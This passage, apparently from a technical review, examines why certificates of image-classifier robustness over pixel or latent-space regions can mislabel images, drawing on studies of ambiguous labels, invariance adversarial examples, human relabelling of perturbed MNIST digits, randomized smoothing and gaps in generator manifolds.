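| Human agreement | 9 | Probably split | A guess at apparent age | Depends on viewing time |
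| Most probable class | 9, if digits normally stand upright | Whichever class is slightly ahead | The commoner group among such faces | The commonest thing that looks like this |

The correct label for a 6 turned upside down depends on what the network is used for. A machine that reads postcodes on upright envelopes should output 9. For loose number tiles on a table, either answer may be right, which is why makers of billiard balls underline the 6 and the 9. At about a quarter turn, the image is not clearly either digit. For the arrow signs, a rule changes the label at 45 degrees, but nobody has written such a rule for digits.

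The chair has a different problem, because complete knowledge of the object doesn't settle its label. A renderer can record that the back is 12 centimetres high, but people can still disagree about whether the object is a chair. The blends in Pavlovic and colleagues' study suggest that judges would split. Choosing the most probable class gives every image a single label, but a 51% chair and a 99% chair get the same one. A specification that relies on this rule has a sharp border where the images change gradually. It is more honest to accept both labels for the intermediate images, or to exclude those images.

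A face doesn't show a person's exact age. A birth record settles whether someone in a photograph was under 18, but a generated face belongs to nobody and has no birth date. Even if the generator was asked for a 17-year-old, some 19-year-olds may well look the same. The label can instead be specified as the apparent age, as estimated by a panel of judges, or as the probability that a person with that face is under 18. A certificate that the network outputs "under 18" for every face in a region therefore cannot mean that all people with such faces are under 18.

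### Objects at unusual angles

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how well people recognize objects from strange views. The pictures were rendered from three-dimensional models in 51 object categories, both upright and rotated, without any background. Each of 24 participants saw a picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and then chose between the right name and a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The wrong name usually came from an image classifier's guesses. Later the participants saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

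| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The pictures and the renderer's record were the same in every row, but people's answers changed with the viewing time. Anyone who uses human agreement as the oracle for a driving system therefore has to decide whether the correct label is what a driver sees at a glance or what an annotator sees with no time limit, when people took two seconds on average.

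The 98.9% probably overstates how well people can name such objects unaided. Ollikka and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't recognise a rotated stretcher may reconsider on seeing that the options are "stretcher" and "matchstick". The participants had also seen the pictures once before, though the researchers expect this had a negligible effect. The classifiers' average needs a caveat too. Nearly half of the rotated poses were included because another network had misclassified them, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects.

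Many of the views that people found hard at 40 milliseconds had the object's long axis pointing at the viewer, as with a corkscrew or a violin. In others, an identifying detail such as a watch's face was hidden. More viewing time helps only if the picture contains the information needed to identify the object and that information takes effort to use.

Real photographs pose the same problem. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) includes photographs of objects such as printers, remote controls and shovels that people find hard to recognise, along with an answer key. The key is useful only because an object's name doesn't depend on what a viewer can make out. In *What happens next and when "next" happens* (2014), extreme foreshortening could lower people's accuracy on three-dimensional objects, but not when they saw the full motion sequence around the difficult view, which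 gave them information missing from the single picture.

### One image with two labels

So far each image has had a scene behind it, real or imagined, and the question was how to name it. The arrow sign shows that one image can have several scenes behind it with different correct labels. Suppose the sign fills the frame, so that neither its post nor the horizon is visible, and the camera is on a motorcycle that leans in bends. Let s be the sign's true rotation, in degrees clockwise, and t the camera's tilt, in degrees anticlockwise. Tilting the camera anticlockwise makes everything in the picture turn clockwise by the same amount, so the arrow appears at

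a = s + t.

The correct label depends only on s, the sign's own rotation, while the pixels depend only on a, the arrow's angle in the picture. An arrow at 52 degrees may come from a sign turned by 52 degrees in front of a level camera, which means "turn right", or from a sign turned by 42 degrees in front of a camera tilted by 10 degrees, which means "ahead". The two pictures are identical, so no network, person or probability calculation can determine the correct label from the pixels.

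If the tilt always stays within 10 degrees either way, an arrow that appears at up to 35 degrees always means "ahead", and one that appears past 55 degrees always means "turn right". In between, either label is possible. A certificate for "ahead" on the range from −10 to 30 degrees is therefore correct in every scene. One that extends to 40 degrees isn't, because a picture at 40 degrees may show a sign that is really turned by 48.

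Weiss and colleagues define a truly ambiguous input as one for which more than one class has a probability above zero. They allow identical inputs to have different correct labels, as with the arrow. In their medical example, an ultrasound image may contain too little information to decide whether a patient has cancer. Two patients can have the same image when only one of them has cancer, so each has a definite label that can't be determined from the image. Weiss and colleagues distinguish this case from an image that has no correct label, such as a picture that isn't an ultrasound scan.

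An image determines its correct label if all the scenes that could produce those pixels in deployment have the same correct label. Only then is the correct label O a function of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues assume when they define it. Otherwise, the label depends on which scene produced the image. Handwritten digits usually meet this condition if the page is upright and the task is to report what a reader would see. If the task is to report what the writer meant, some digits don't. An image from a single camera often doesn't determine distance, because a small car nearby and a large one further away can look alike.

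Whether a picture passes the test depends as much on the range of scenes as on the picture itself. If the camera is bolted level, every arrow picture in the example passes except those too dark to show a sign. The same pictures fail if the camera is on a motorcycle, and the latent region doesn't specify which camera will be used.

Some specifications on images alone cannot be met. Suppose an engineer gives a renderer both s and t and requires the classifier to output the label that belongs to s. The inputs (52, 0) and (42, 10) produce the same picture, but the specification requires "turn right" for the first and "ahead" for the second. No network can satisfy it, so a verifier's counterexample would reflect a fault in the specification. An invariance specification hides this conflict because it leaves out t, so a network can satisfy it and still misread the sign whenever the camera leans.

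The engineer can keep the certified region within the range where all scenes have the same label, here up to 35 degrees for "ahead". Where the labels differ, the specification can accept either label or require the network to report that it cannot determine the label. Otherwise, the network needs another input that distinguishes the scenes, such as a tilt sensor reading or the preceding video frames, and the verifier must also cover that input.

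## Why closeness to a labelled image does not guarantee the same label

An engineer who copies a photograph's label onto a whole region assumes that every image close enough to the photograph has the same correct label. Tramèr and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption fails, and much of their analysis holds for any distance measure, including distance in a latent space.

### Two opposite mistakes

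Let x be a photograph that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x* be another image at a distance of at most ε from it. Tramèr and colleagues define the two kinds of adversarial example as follows:

- x* is a *sensitivity adversarial example* if f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- x* is an *invariance adversarial example* if f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) differs from O(x) and is not "no label".

The oracle appears only in the definition of invariance adversarial examples, so verifiers can search for sensitivity adversarial examples without knowing any new correct labels. But under the definition of sensitivity, every change in the network's answer within distance ε counts as a mistake, which is right only if all images within that distance have the same correct label.

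Adding an oracle for the true label fixes the definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a changed image as adversarial only if its true label is still that of the original, and excludes changes that lead outside the set of meaningful inputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, uses an oracle that stands in for human judgement and can also classify an image as nonsensical. Under these definitions, a real change of class never counts as an error. However, applying them to a new image requires finding out what it shows, whereas a computer can check a distance by itself.

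Resisting sensitivity adversarial examples does not protect a classifier against invariance errors, in which the true label changes but the prediction does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns one class for every image. This classifier has no sensitivity adversarial examples, but it mislabels every image from the other classes.

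Their less trivial example uses points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier decides which sphere a point lies on by measuring its distance from the centre, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still scores nearly 100% on test points. Changing only those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. A point can also move along the outer sphere until the ignored coordinates account for enough of its distance from the centre that the classifier wrongly places it on the inner sphere.

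### The nearest image of another class

Tramèr and colleagues write the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation of an image x with label y as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor "no label" },

where Δ is the change to the image and ‖Δ‖ its size. In words, ε*(x) is the distance to the nearest image that belongs to another class.

Suppose that the arrow signs differ only in rotation and that distance is the difference in degrees. A sign at 10 degrees is 35 degrees from the nearest "turn right" sign, while a sign at 40 degrees is only 5 degrees away. If the engineer uses a radius of 20 degrees for both, the region around the first sign runs from −10 to 30 degrees and contains no class change, but a classifier that fails on an ordinary "ahead" sign at 35 degrees would still pass. The region around the second sign runs from 20 to 60 degrees, so a classifier certified to answer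 "ahead" throughout it would mislabel every sign in the region past 45 degrees. A radius of 5 degrees would be safe for both signs, but the regions would cover only 5 to 15 degrees and 35 to 45 degrees.

The "turn right" sign at 50 degrees is only 10 degrees from the "ahead" sign at 40, while the "ahead" sign at −40 is 80 degrees from it. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for every image x, each image with the same label as x is closer to x than each image with a different label. Distance in rotation angle is therefore not aligned.

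### Why an aligned distance would solve the task

Lemma 4 of the paper states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every image. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance, and collect one correctly labelled image for each class. For handwritten digits, that makes ten pictures.
2. Take any new image x, whose correct label y nobody has told the program.
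3. One of the collected images has the label y, and all the others have different labels.
4. By alignment, the collected image with the label y is closer to x than any of the others.
5. So the program can measure the distance from x to each collected image and return the label of the nearest, which is always right.

If the definition of alignment also covers images without a label, adding one meaningless picture to the collection handles them. The proof of the converse is just as short. Given a perfect classifier, the distance that is 0 between two images with the same predicted label and 1 otherwise is aligned. A perfect classifier can therefore be built from an aligned distance, and vice versa, with little extra work. The published proof uses sequences of images at growing and shrinking distances, but it ends with the same nearest-neighbour classifier.

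There is good reason to doubt that a simple distance formula, such as the largest change in any pixel, is aligned with what people see. If it were, ten labelled pictures and the formula would be enough to read everybody's handwritten digits.

### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma leaves open whether an aligned distance exists, and it implies nothing about a single image. An aligned distance has to put all images in the right order as seen from every image, whereas a certificate needs only one region around one photograph that contains no class change. Any radius below ε*(x) gives such a region, and ε*(x) is above zero unless x lies right at the border of its class.

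Tramèr and colleagues build an artificial task in which the safe radius is known exactly. Each input is a list of numbers, the first of which is 1/2 or −1/2, and the correct label is the sign of that first number. Changing every number by less than 1/2 therefore cannot change the label. They describe a classifier that uses only the second number, which is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up training data. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered data, and its answer does not change when each number changes by up to 0.99. For changes between 0.5 and 0.99, an opponent can always flip the correct label without changing the classifier's answer.

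The safe radius is easy to find in this task because the oracle is a formula, as it is for the arrow signs. For photographs, proving that a radius is safe requires showing that O(x′) = y for every image x′ within it, which is the assumption the radius was meant to justify. People can lower an estimate of ε*(x) by finding one picture within the estimated radius that they agree belongs to another class, but their judgements cannot prove that a region is free of class changes. The definition also does not cover images without a label, so a region with a radius smaller than ε*(x) may still contain blank or garbled pictures.

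### The experiment on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far accepted radii exceeded the safe ones on MNIST digits, at the time the only image dataset on which networks had learned to resist large amounts of noise. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, after rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels in the 28-by-28 image, and shearing and resizing them. It then moved the test digit towards the match as far as the noise limit allowed. In a second version, the program could change only a few pixels, but by any amount, and its successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

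One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half altered and half unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, changed by any amount | 55% |
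| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The jump in the last row is less surprising given how the digits look. MNIST strokes are close to white (1) and the background is close to black (0). With a limit of 0.4, one can nearly erase a stroke by dimming it to 0.6 and lightening the black around it to 0.4. The other strokes can stay at full brightness. With a limit of 0.3, the same stroke is still at 0.7 against a background of 0.3 and remains easy to see.

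Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of the MNIST test digits when every pixel changes by up to 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations of that size, it matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

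These figures are almost exactly those of a network that always repeats the original label. People changed their reading of 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a network would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, and the network gives the original label as guaranteed, even on pictures that people now read as another digit.

The result shows that class changes exist around most of the digits tested, and a certificate covers the whole region however rare they are. The 88% does not estimate how often class changes occur inside the certified region, because one person altered the digits by hand while trying to change their class. MNIST is also a very simple dataset, and 0.4 is nearly thirteen times the limit of 8/255 that is common for colour photographs.

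### Colour photographs and later results

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem in photographs, especially those with small objects. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by 19, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Random noise of the same size is invisible, so any radius large enough to include all such noise also includes the pineapple image.

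Later work has found that alterations within the usual size limit can change a picture's class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The network withstood a standard set of attacks of size 8/255 on 73.71% of the test pictures, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general AI model, then classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence.

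By this rule, 727 pictures were no longer valid. In 39% of them, most raters gave the same answer as the network rather than the benchmark's label, and these pictures often clearly showed something from the other class. The rest showed no clear object. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate, and the validity rule is one of several possible. Still, the benchmark counts roughly 280 pictures as network errors even though most raters agreed with the network.

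Pictures whose class changes while the network's answer stays the same would be more worrying for a certificate. Any such pictures would be among the 7,371 on which the network kept its answer, and nobody looked at these. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all of them correctly when they estimated human accuracy on the attacked pictures at about 90%.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* reports an experiment on larger photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks trained to resist noise to guide changes to pictures of animals, then showed each picture for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose among nine categories. With a total change of 30, about 90% of the answers differed from the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

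Random changes of that size hardly affected how people categorized an image. Changes guided by an ordinary network, or made by blending in a picture of the target category, also had little effect. A radius can therefore look safe in every test with random noise and still contain pictures that most people would put in another category. The viewing time was short, but varying it between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

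Less is known about large changes that leave the network's answer the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) searches for such changes and calls it an open question whether training against small changes helps against large ones. The MNIST results suggest that it may hurt. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained to resist noise of 0.3 kept the original label on 92% of digits attacked with that much noise but on only 7% at 0.4. Although its resistance fell sharply just past the noise level used in training, it still missed real changes of class beyond that level. Even a network trained only up to 0.2 missed more class changes of size 0.3 and above than a network without such training.

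### Distance in a latent space

Lemma 4 also applies to latent distance, because its proof does not depend on how the distance is computed. Latent distance may well fit the oracle better than pixel distance does, since a face turned by five degrees usually stays near the original in latent space while its pixels change a lot. The proof also gives a quick test, which is to encode one labelled photograph per class, then encode other labelled photographs and check whether each has the same label as the nearest photograph in the first group. A single failure proves that latent distance is not aligned with the oracle, though a small region around a particular photograph may still be safe.

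Latent distance also depends on the arbitrary units of each coordinate. Within a distance of 1 of the arrow sign at z = (10, 0.8), the sign can turn by at most one degree, but the light can drop to zero and leave a black picture. Real latent coordinates have no units, but their scale is still arbitrary. If a generator's first layer is changed to divide a coordinate by ten, the generator can still make the same pictures, but a step of 1 in that coordinate now has the effect that a step of 0.1 had before.

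Class borders also run through the latent space of any generator that produces images of several classes. The image changes continuously with the latent vector, so the correct label must change or disappear somewhere on the line between the latent vectors of an "ahead" sign and a "turn right" sign. Two latent vectors on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together and still not share a label.

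Limits on classifier robustness bear on how many latent vectors lie near such a border. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on how robust any classification function can be when its inputs come from a smooth generator. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends the approach to generators that take the class as an input. Since the limits hold for any classification function, they also hold for the oracle, so we can work out what they imply for latent regions.

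The main tool in the 2020 paper is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose latent vectors follow the standard normal distribution, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional standard normal. If a set of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), then the vectors within a distance r of that set have probability at least Φ(a + r). This bound doesn't depend on the number of latent coordinates.

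Suppose a digit generator produces each of the ten digits 10% of the time. The latent vectors that don't produce a 7 have total probability 0.9, which is Φ(1.28). The latent vectors within distance 1 of at least one of these have total probability at least Φ(2.28), or 98.9%. So at most 1.1% of latent vectors produce a 7 and are more than 1 away from every vector that doesn't. Since 10% of latent vectors produce a 7, at least 89% of those are within distance 1 of a vector that doesn't. The same calculation works for the other digits and other distances.

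| Latent distance | Smallest possible share of latent vectors with a differently labelled or unlabelled image within that distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 89% |

For comparison, two random latent vectors with 128 coordinates are typically about 16 apart. A box that lets each coordinate vary by 0.1 contains every point within 0.1 of its centre, so at least 16% of such boxes around random latent vectors reach a class change or an image without a label. The true shares are higher, because the inequality is exact only when the border of a class is a flat plane, and ten classes can't all have such borders.

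The calculation assumes one generator for all classes. With a separate generator for each class, the label may be constant over the whole latent space, provided that each generator produces only images of its own class. The encodings of clear, carefully chosen photographs may also lie further from the class borders than random latent vectors. The table therefore doesn't show that any particular region contains wrongly labelled images, but it makes a default radius hard to justify.

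### Flipped answers in a study of bird classifiers

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifiers in latent space and measures how often small latent steps change their predictions. It compares an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named attributes of the object and then uses them to predict the class. The two classifiers share a pretrained base network.

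Zhang and colleagues used two generators, one for images of 200 bird species and one for images of ten broad classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They added noise to the latent vector, generated the new image and checked whether each classifier's prediction changed. Both generators had an extra inner layer that represents attributes, 15 for the birds and 18 for the broad classes, and small classifiers applied to this layer were used to detect which attributes had changed. The results are averages over five random sets of 200 images.

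| Size of latent step | Birds: attributes changed, of 15 | Birds: ordinary classifier changes its answer | Birds: bottleneck model changes its answer | Broad classes: attributes changed, of 18 | Broad classes: either model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.32 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 2.11 | 0% |
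| 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 8.36 | 0.02% |

The 27.1% is not an error rate, because some of the changed answers may be correct. If a step changes the markings on a bird's wing and the classifier names a different species, the new answer may be right. If the bird still looks the same to any expert, the classifier is too sensitive. At the smallest step, an average of 0.40 of the 15 attributes changed, so at most 40% of those steps changed any of them. The averages don't show whether the answers changed on the same images as the attributes. The original bird dataset describes 112 attributes, so a bird can also change in ways that the 15 don't cover.

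Zhang and colleagues found that changes in the classifier's answer tracked shifts in the bottleneck model's attribute predictions more closely than they tracked the number of attributes changed in the generator. This suggests that the classifier's sensitivity plays a part, but a larger real change in the bird would also shift those predictions more. To separate the two explanations, people who can identify the birds would need to label them before and after each step.

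The study has no independent labels for its generated images, so it uses the class on which the two classifiers agree and leaves out images on which they disagree. If both classifiers make the same mistake, that mistake counts as the correct label. The reported accuracies therefore measure how consistent the classifiers are.

The certificates use randomized smoothing, which differs from the bounding methods that most verifiers use. It replaces the classifier with a vote. The program adds random noise to the latent vector 1,000 times, generates and classifies an image each time, and returns the most common answer. If σ is the size of the noise and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, the vote stays the same for every latent vector within

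R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, with σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.11. The 1,000 trials only estimate the probabilities, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It covers only the vote, and the original classifier's output may well change within that distance.

For the birds at σ = 0.1, the ordinary classifier's vote matched the reference label on 81.7% of images, with an average certified radius of 0.103. The bottleneck model's vote matched on 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092. For the broad classes both votes always matched, and at σ = 0.3 the radius reached 0.74.

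Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability on the broad classes to how different these classes are from one another. The generator may also contribute. It is a BigGAN, which normally takes the class as a separate input, so a latent step that leaves this input unchanged would tend to keep the object the same. Adding five similar classes to the task raised the ordinary classifier's rate of changed answers at the largest step from 0.02% to 12.8%. A latent distance that is safe for classes as different as cats and ships may therefore be too large for similar classes.

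Within the certified radius of 0.74, a step can change several of the 18 attributes. The table gives 8.36 changed attributes at a distance of 0.8, and the number at 0.5 was 4.09. The certificate is correct for those images if a ship that has lost or gained that many attributes is still a ship, but no one in the study judged this.

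## Realistic, valid and in-distribution images, and why latent regions contain others

A small step in latent space can turn an image of one bird into an image of a different bird, or into a feathery smear. Researchers may call the smear unrealistic, invalid, out of distribution or off-manifold. These terms mean different things, and one can apply to an image when the others don't.

### Four properties of an image

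Riccio and Tonella define a *valid* input as one that human experts recognise as part of the task and can confidently give one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, even though the classifier will output the name of some animal. The oracle O returns a label for a valid image and "no label" for an invalid one.

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image *realistic* if it is a plausible sample from a distribution P that somebody has to specify. A scanned digit is realistic if P is a distribution of handwritten digits, but not if P is a distribution of natural photographs. For a certificate, P should be the distribution of images the deployed camera returns.

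An *in-distribution* image meets the same condition, but P is the distribution that the training images came from. An image of a road event that the training set lacks can be realistic without being in-distribution.

An *on-manifold* image lies on or close to the manifold, the thin set of pixel patterns that natural data for the task occupy. Even the runway pictures of 8 by 16 pixels allow about 10³⁰⁸ combinations of grey levels, nearly all of which look like static. A rare scene belongs to the manifold as much as a common one does, because membership doesn't depend on how often a scene occurs.

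| Image | Task | Valid | Realistic | In-distribution | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | Naming animals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cartoon dog | Naming animals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lorry lying across a motorway, with no accidents in the training set | Spotting obstacles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Photograph of a bare wall | Naming animals | No | Yes | No | No |
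| Sharp fur and leaves that form no object | Naming animals | No | No | No | No |

The cartoon's row is based on the assumption that nobody holds a poster up to the camera. Sharpness isn't one of the four properties, as the last row shows. Riccio and Tonella found pictures like the one in that row among images generated to test an ImageNet classifier, and automated checks accepted them because their fine detail resembled that of the training photographs.

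A valid image can still have the wrong label for a specification. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows three generated images that all caused a digit classifier to give an unexpected answer. People still read one as the expected 9 and another as a different digit. The third isn't a digit at all, and it is the only invalid one. A validity filter therefore lets through images whose class has changed.

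The premises behind a certificate concern labels and the deployed camera, so they need the notions of valid and realistic images. The other two notions are substitutes that a computer can estimate from training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, even equate a network's valid inputs with its training distribution. Under that definition the overturned lorry is invalid, although an engineer would want a proof to cover such a picture.

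### Long and short latent vectors

Many generators are trained on latent vectors whose coordinates are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. With 128 coordinates, the squared length of the vector averages 128, because the square of each coordinate averages 1, so the length is about 11.3. The squared length has a standard deviation of 16, which corresponds to about 0.7 for the length. Nearly every training vector therefore has a length between 9 and 13.5, and vectors near the origin almost never occur, even though the density is highest there.

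Regions chosen for a certificate aren't limited to vectors of typical length. The midpoint between two random vectors has coordinates with half the variance, so its length is about 8.0, nearly five standard deviations below the typical length. Fewer than one random vector in 200,000 is that short. The latent segment between two photographs may well pass through a similarly short vector at its midpoint, but these numbers are only a guide for photographs, because an encoder's outputs follow the standard normal distribution loosely at best.

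The same problem is harder to notice in a box. Suppose the centre is a typical vector of length 11.3 and each coordinate can move by up to 0.3 either way. Moving to a random point in the box adds 0.03 per coordinate to the squared length on average, or 3.8 in total, so the length becomes about 11.5. The longest vector in the box is the corner where every coordinate has moved 0.3 away from zero. Coordinates have an average absolute value of 0.8, so the squared length grows by 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 128, or about 61, plus 128 × 0.09, or about 12. This raises it from 128 to about 201, which gives a length of 14.2.

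| Point | Length | Standard deviations from 11.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the box | 11.3 | 0 |
| Random point of the box | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| Longest of a million random points | about 12.3 | 1.4 |
| Outermost corner | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Point closest to the origin | 8.8 | 3.5 |

A million random points drawn from the box will all look like ordinary latent vectors. A point near the outermost corner must lie on the outward side of the centre in all 128 coordinates, which has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of happening. But the verifier has to bound the network's output at that corner too.

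A latent vector of unusual length may still produce a good picture, but training put hardly any pressure on the generator to make one, and some generators cope much better than others. The BigGAN team tried feeding their large image generator latent vectors from a narrower distribution than it had trained on, to get cleaner pictures. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) quotes their finding that only 16% of models were suited to this, or 60% with an extra training term.

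A vector can have a typical length and still be unusual. The vector whose 128 coordinates all equal 1 has length √128, or about 11.3, yet no random draw would look like it. Theis makes the same point about images drawn from a Gaussian, where fixing the length constrains little more than the contrast.

Some test generators instead keep the latent vector within bounds. Maryam and colleagues limit each coordinate to the range that occurred in training, to prevent unrealistic images. This keeps any single coordinate from becoming extreme, but the outermost corner of the box usually still satisfies the limits, because a coordinate that moves from 1 to 1.3 stays well inside any such range. Limits of −4 and 4 even allow a vector of length 45.

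### Gaps between classes

Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can change continuously into a picture of a cat without at some point showing neither. If it can't, real images form disconnected sets, and a generator can't reproduce these sets without also producing some of the unrealistic images between them.

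To prove this, let A be the set of all pictures of birds, and suppose that every picture of any other animal differs from every picture in A by at least D, in some measure of pixel distance. Take a latent box that contains a vector z₀ whose image is a bird and a vector z₁ whose image is a cat. The straight line between them stays inside the box. Along this line, the distance from the generated image to the nearest bird picture is 0 at z₀ and at least D at z₁. A generator is a chain of continuous operations, so this distance changes continuously and equals D/2 somewhere on the line. The image there isn't a bird, because its distance from A is above zero, and it isn't any other animal, because those are all at least D away.

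The line contains a stretch of such images. If the generator never changes an image by more than L times the size of the latent step, crossing the gap takes a latent step of at least D/L. A generator with a larger L can make the stretch shorter but can't remove it.

Khayatkhoei and colleagues illustrate this with real data that take only the values −2 and 2. The latent variable is uniform between −1 and 1, and a continuous generator that produces both values must also produce every value between them. If it crosses from one to the other within a latent interval of width 0.002, only one sample in a thousand falls in the gap. A tester might call that generator excellent, but any latent interval that contains the crossing includes points that map to all the false values.

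Tanielian and colleagues used the argument to bound precision, the share of generated samples that fall within the real data. They assume Gaussian latent vectors and real data that consist of two equally large islands a distance D apart, with the generator sampling both islands equally often. Under these assumptions, precision is at most about 96% when D/L is 0.1, 81% when D/L is 0.5 and 64% when D/L is 1. The bound falls further as the number of islands grows. In a two-dimensional test with 25 islands far apart, the best attainable precision was close to zero.

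They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and ranked its samples by how steeply the image changed with the latent vector. The steepest samples, which lie in the gaps, included shapes that resembled both a 0 and a 6. The steepest samples from a GAN trained on clothing included shoes of impossible shapes. On a synthetic dataset of nine clusters, keeping only the 70% of samples with the gentlest slopes left almost no false ones.

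The argument depends on a gap between classes, which some tasks don't have. Between the arrow signs for "ahead" and "turn right" there are real signs at 44, 45 and 46 degrees, so a box that crosses the border contains class changes but need not contain anything unrealistic. Tanielian and colleagues expect gaps in datasets of symbols that people designed to be easy to tell apart, such as digits. This is uncertain even for digits, because people disagreed to some extent about nearly 40% of the handwritten digits in Pavlovic and colleagues' study. If some real digits lie between two classes, the path between those classes may run through ambiguous digits instead of meaningless ones.

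Giving the generator the class as a separate input, or using one generator per class, means that it no longer has to cross from one class to another, such as from birds to cats, but any gaps within a class remain. Tanielian and colleagues examined BigGAN's images of single ImageNet classes, including bubbles, which appear in many unrelated settings. There too, the faulty images were concentrated where the generator's slope was steepest.

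Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, show a related fault. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) defines a hallucination as a generated sample that lies outside the support of the real data, or in a part of that support with negligible probability. In its experiments, a model trained on one-dimensional data with several peaks generated 100 million samples. Some landed between neighbouring peaks, where there was practically no real data. These samples became rarer with more training data.

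### Parts of the latent space that training neglected

Bad images can also come from latent vectors that lie right beside the code of a good photograph. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, explain how this happens in a common type of autoencoder. For each image x, the encoder returns a centre μ and a spread σ, and the decoder D receives a random latent vector from around μ. For small σ, the average reconstruction error is roughly

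‖x − D(μ)‖² + σ² T(μ),

where T(μ) measures how strongly the decoder's output reacts to small changes at μ. The second term grows with σ, so training for accurate reconstruction shrinks the spread. A further training term normally pulls every code towards the standard normal distribution and works against this. Designers of latent diffusion models often give that term a weight of about one millionth, because it harms reconstruction, and σ then collapses almost to zero.

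This kind of training covers only a very thin set of latent vectors. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Li and colleagues found that the codes had collapsed into a needle-like shape. Small random errors during generation pushed latent vectors off the needle, and the decoder produced points outside the data. This system had a lower reconstruction error than one with more widely spread codes, but its samples were much worse. The problem therefore can't be detected from reconstruction error on the training images.

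Their remedy adds a penalty proportional to 1/σ², which counters the pressure to shrink σ, the spread of each code. The two balance at σ = (λ/T)^(1/4), where λ is the penalty's strength and T is the decoder's sensitivity. Where the decoder is 16 times as sensitive, σ is half as large. The penalty makes the decoder more tolerant close to each code, but the range it tolerates isn't tied to the size of a latent region. If σ is 0.01 and the box around a photograph's code has a half-width of 0.3, the box extends 30 times as far as the noise the decoder has learned to handle.

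The toy problem has only two dimensions, and few verification studies use latent diffusion models, but the mechanism applies to any autoencoder trained mainly for accurate reconstruction.

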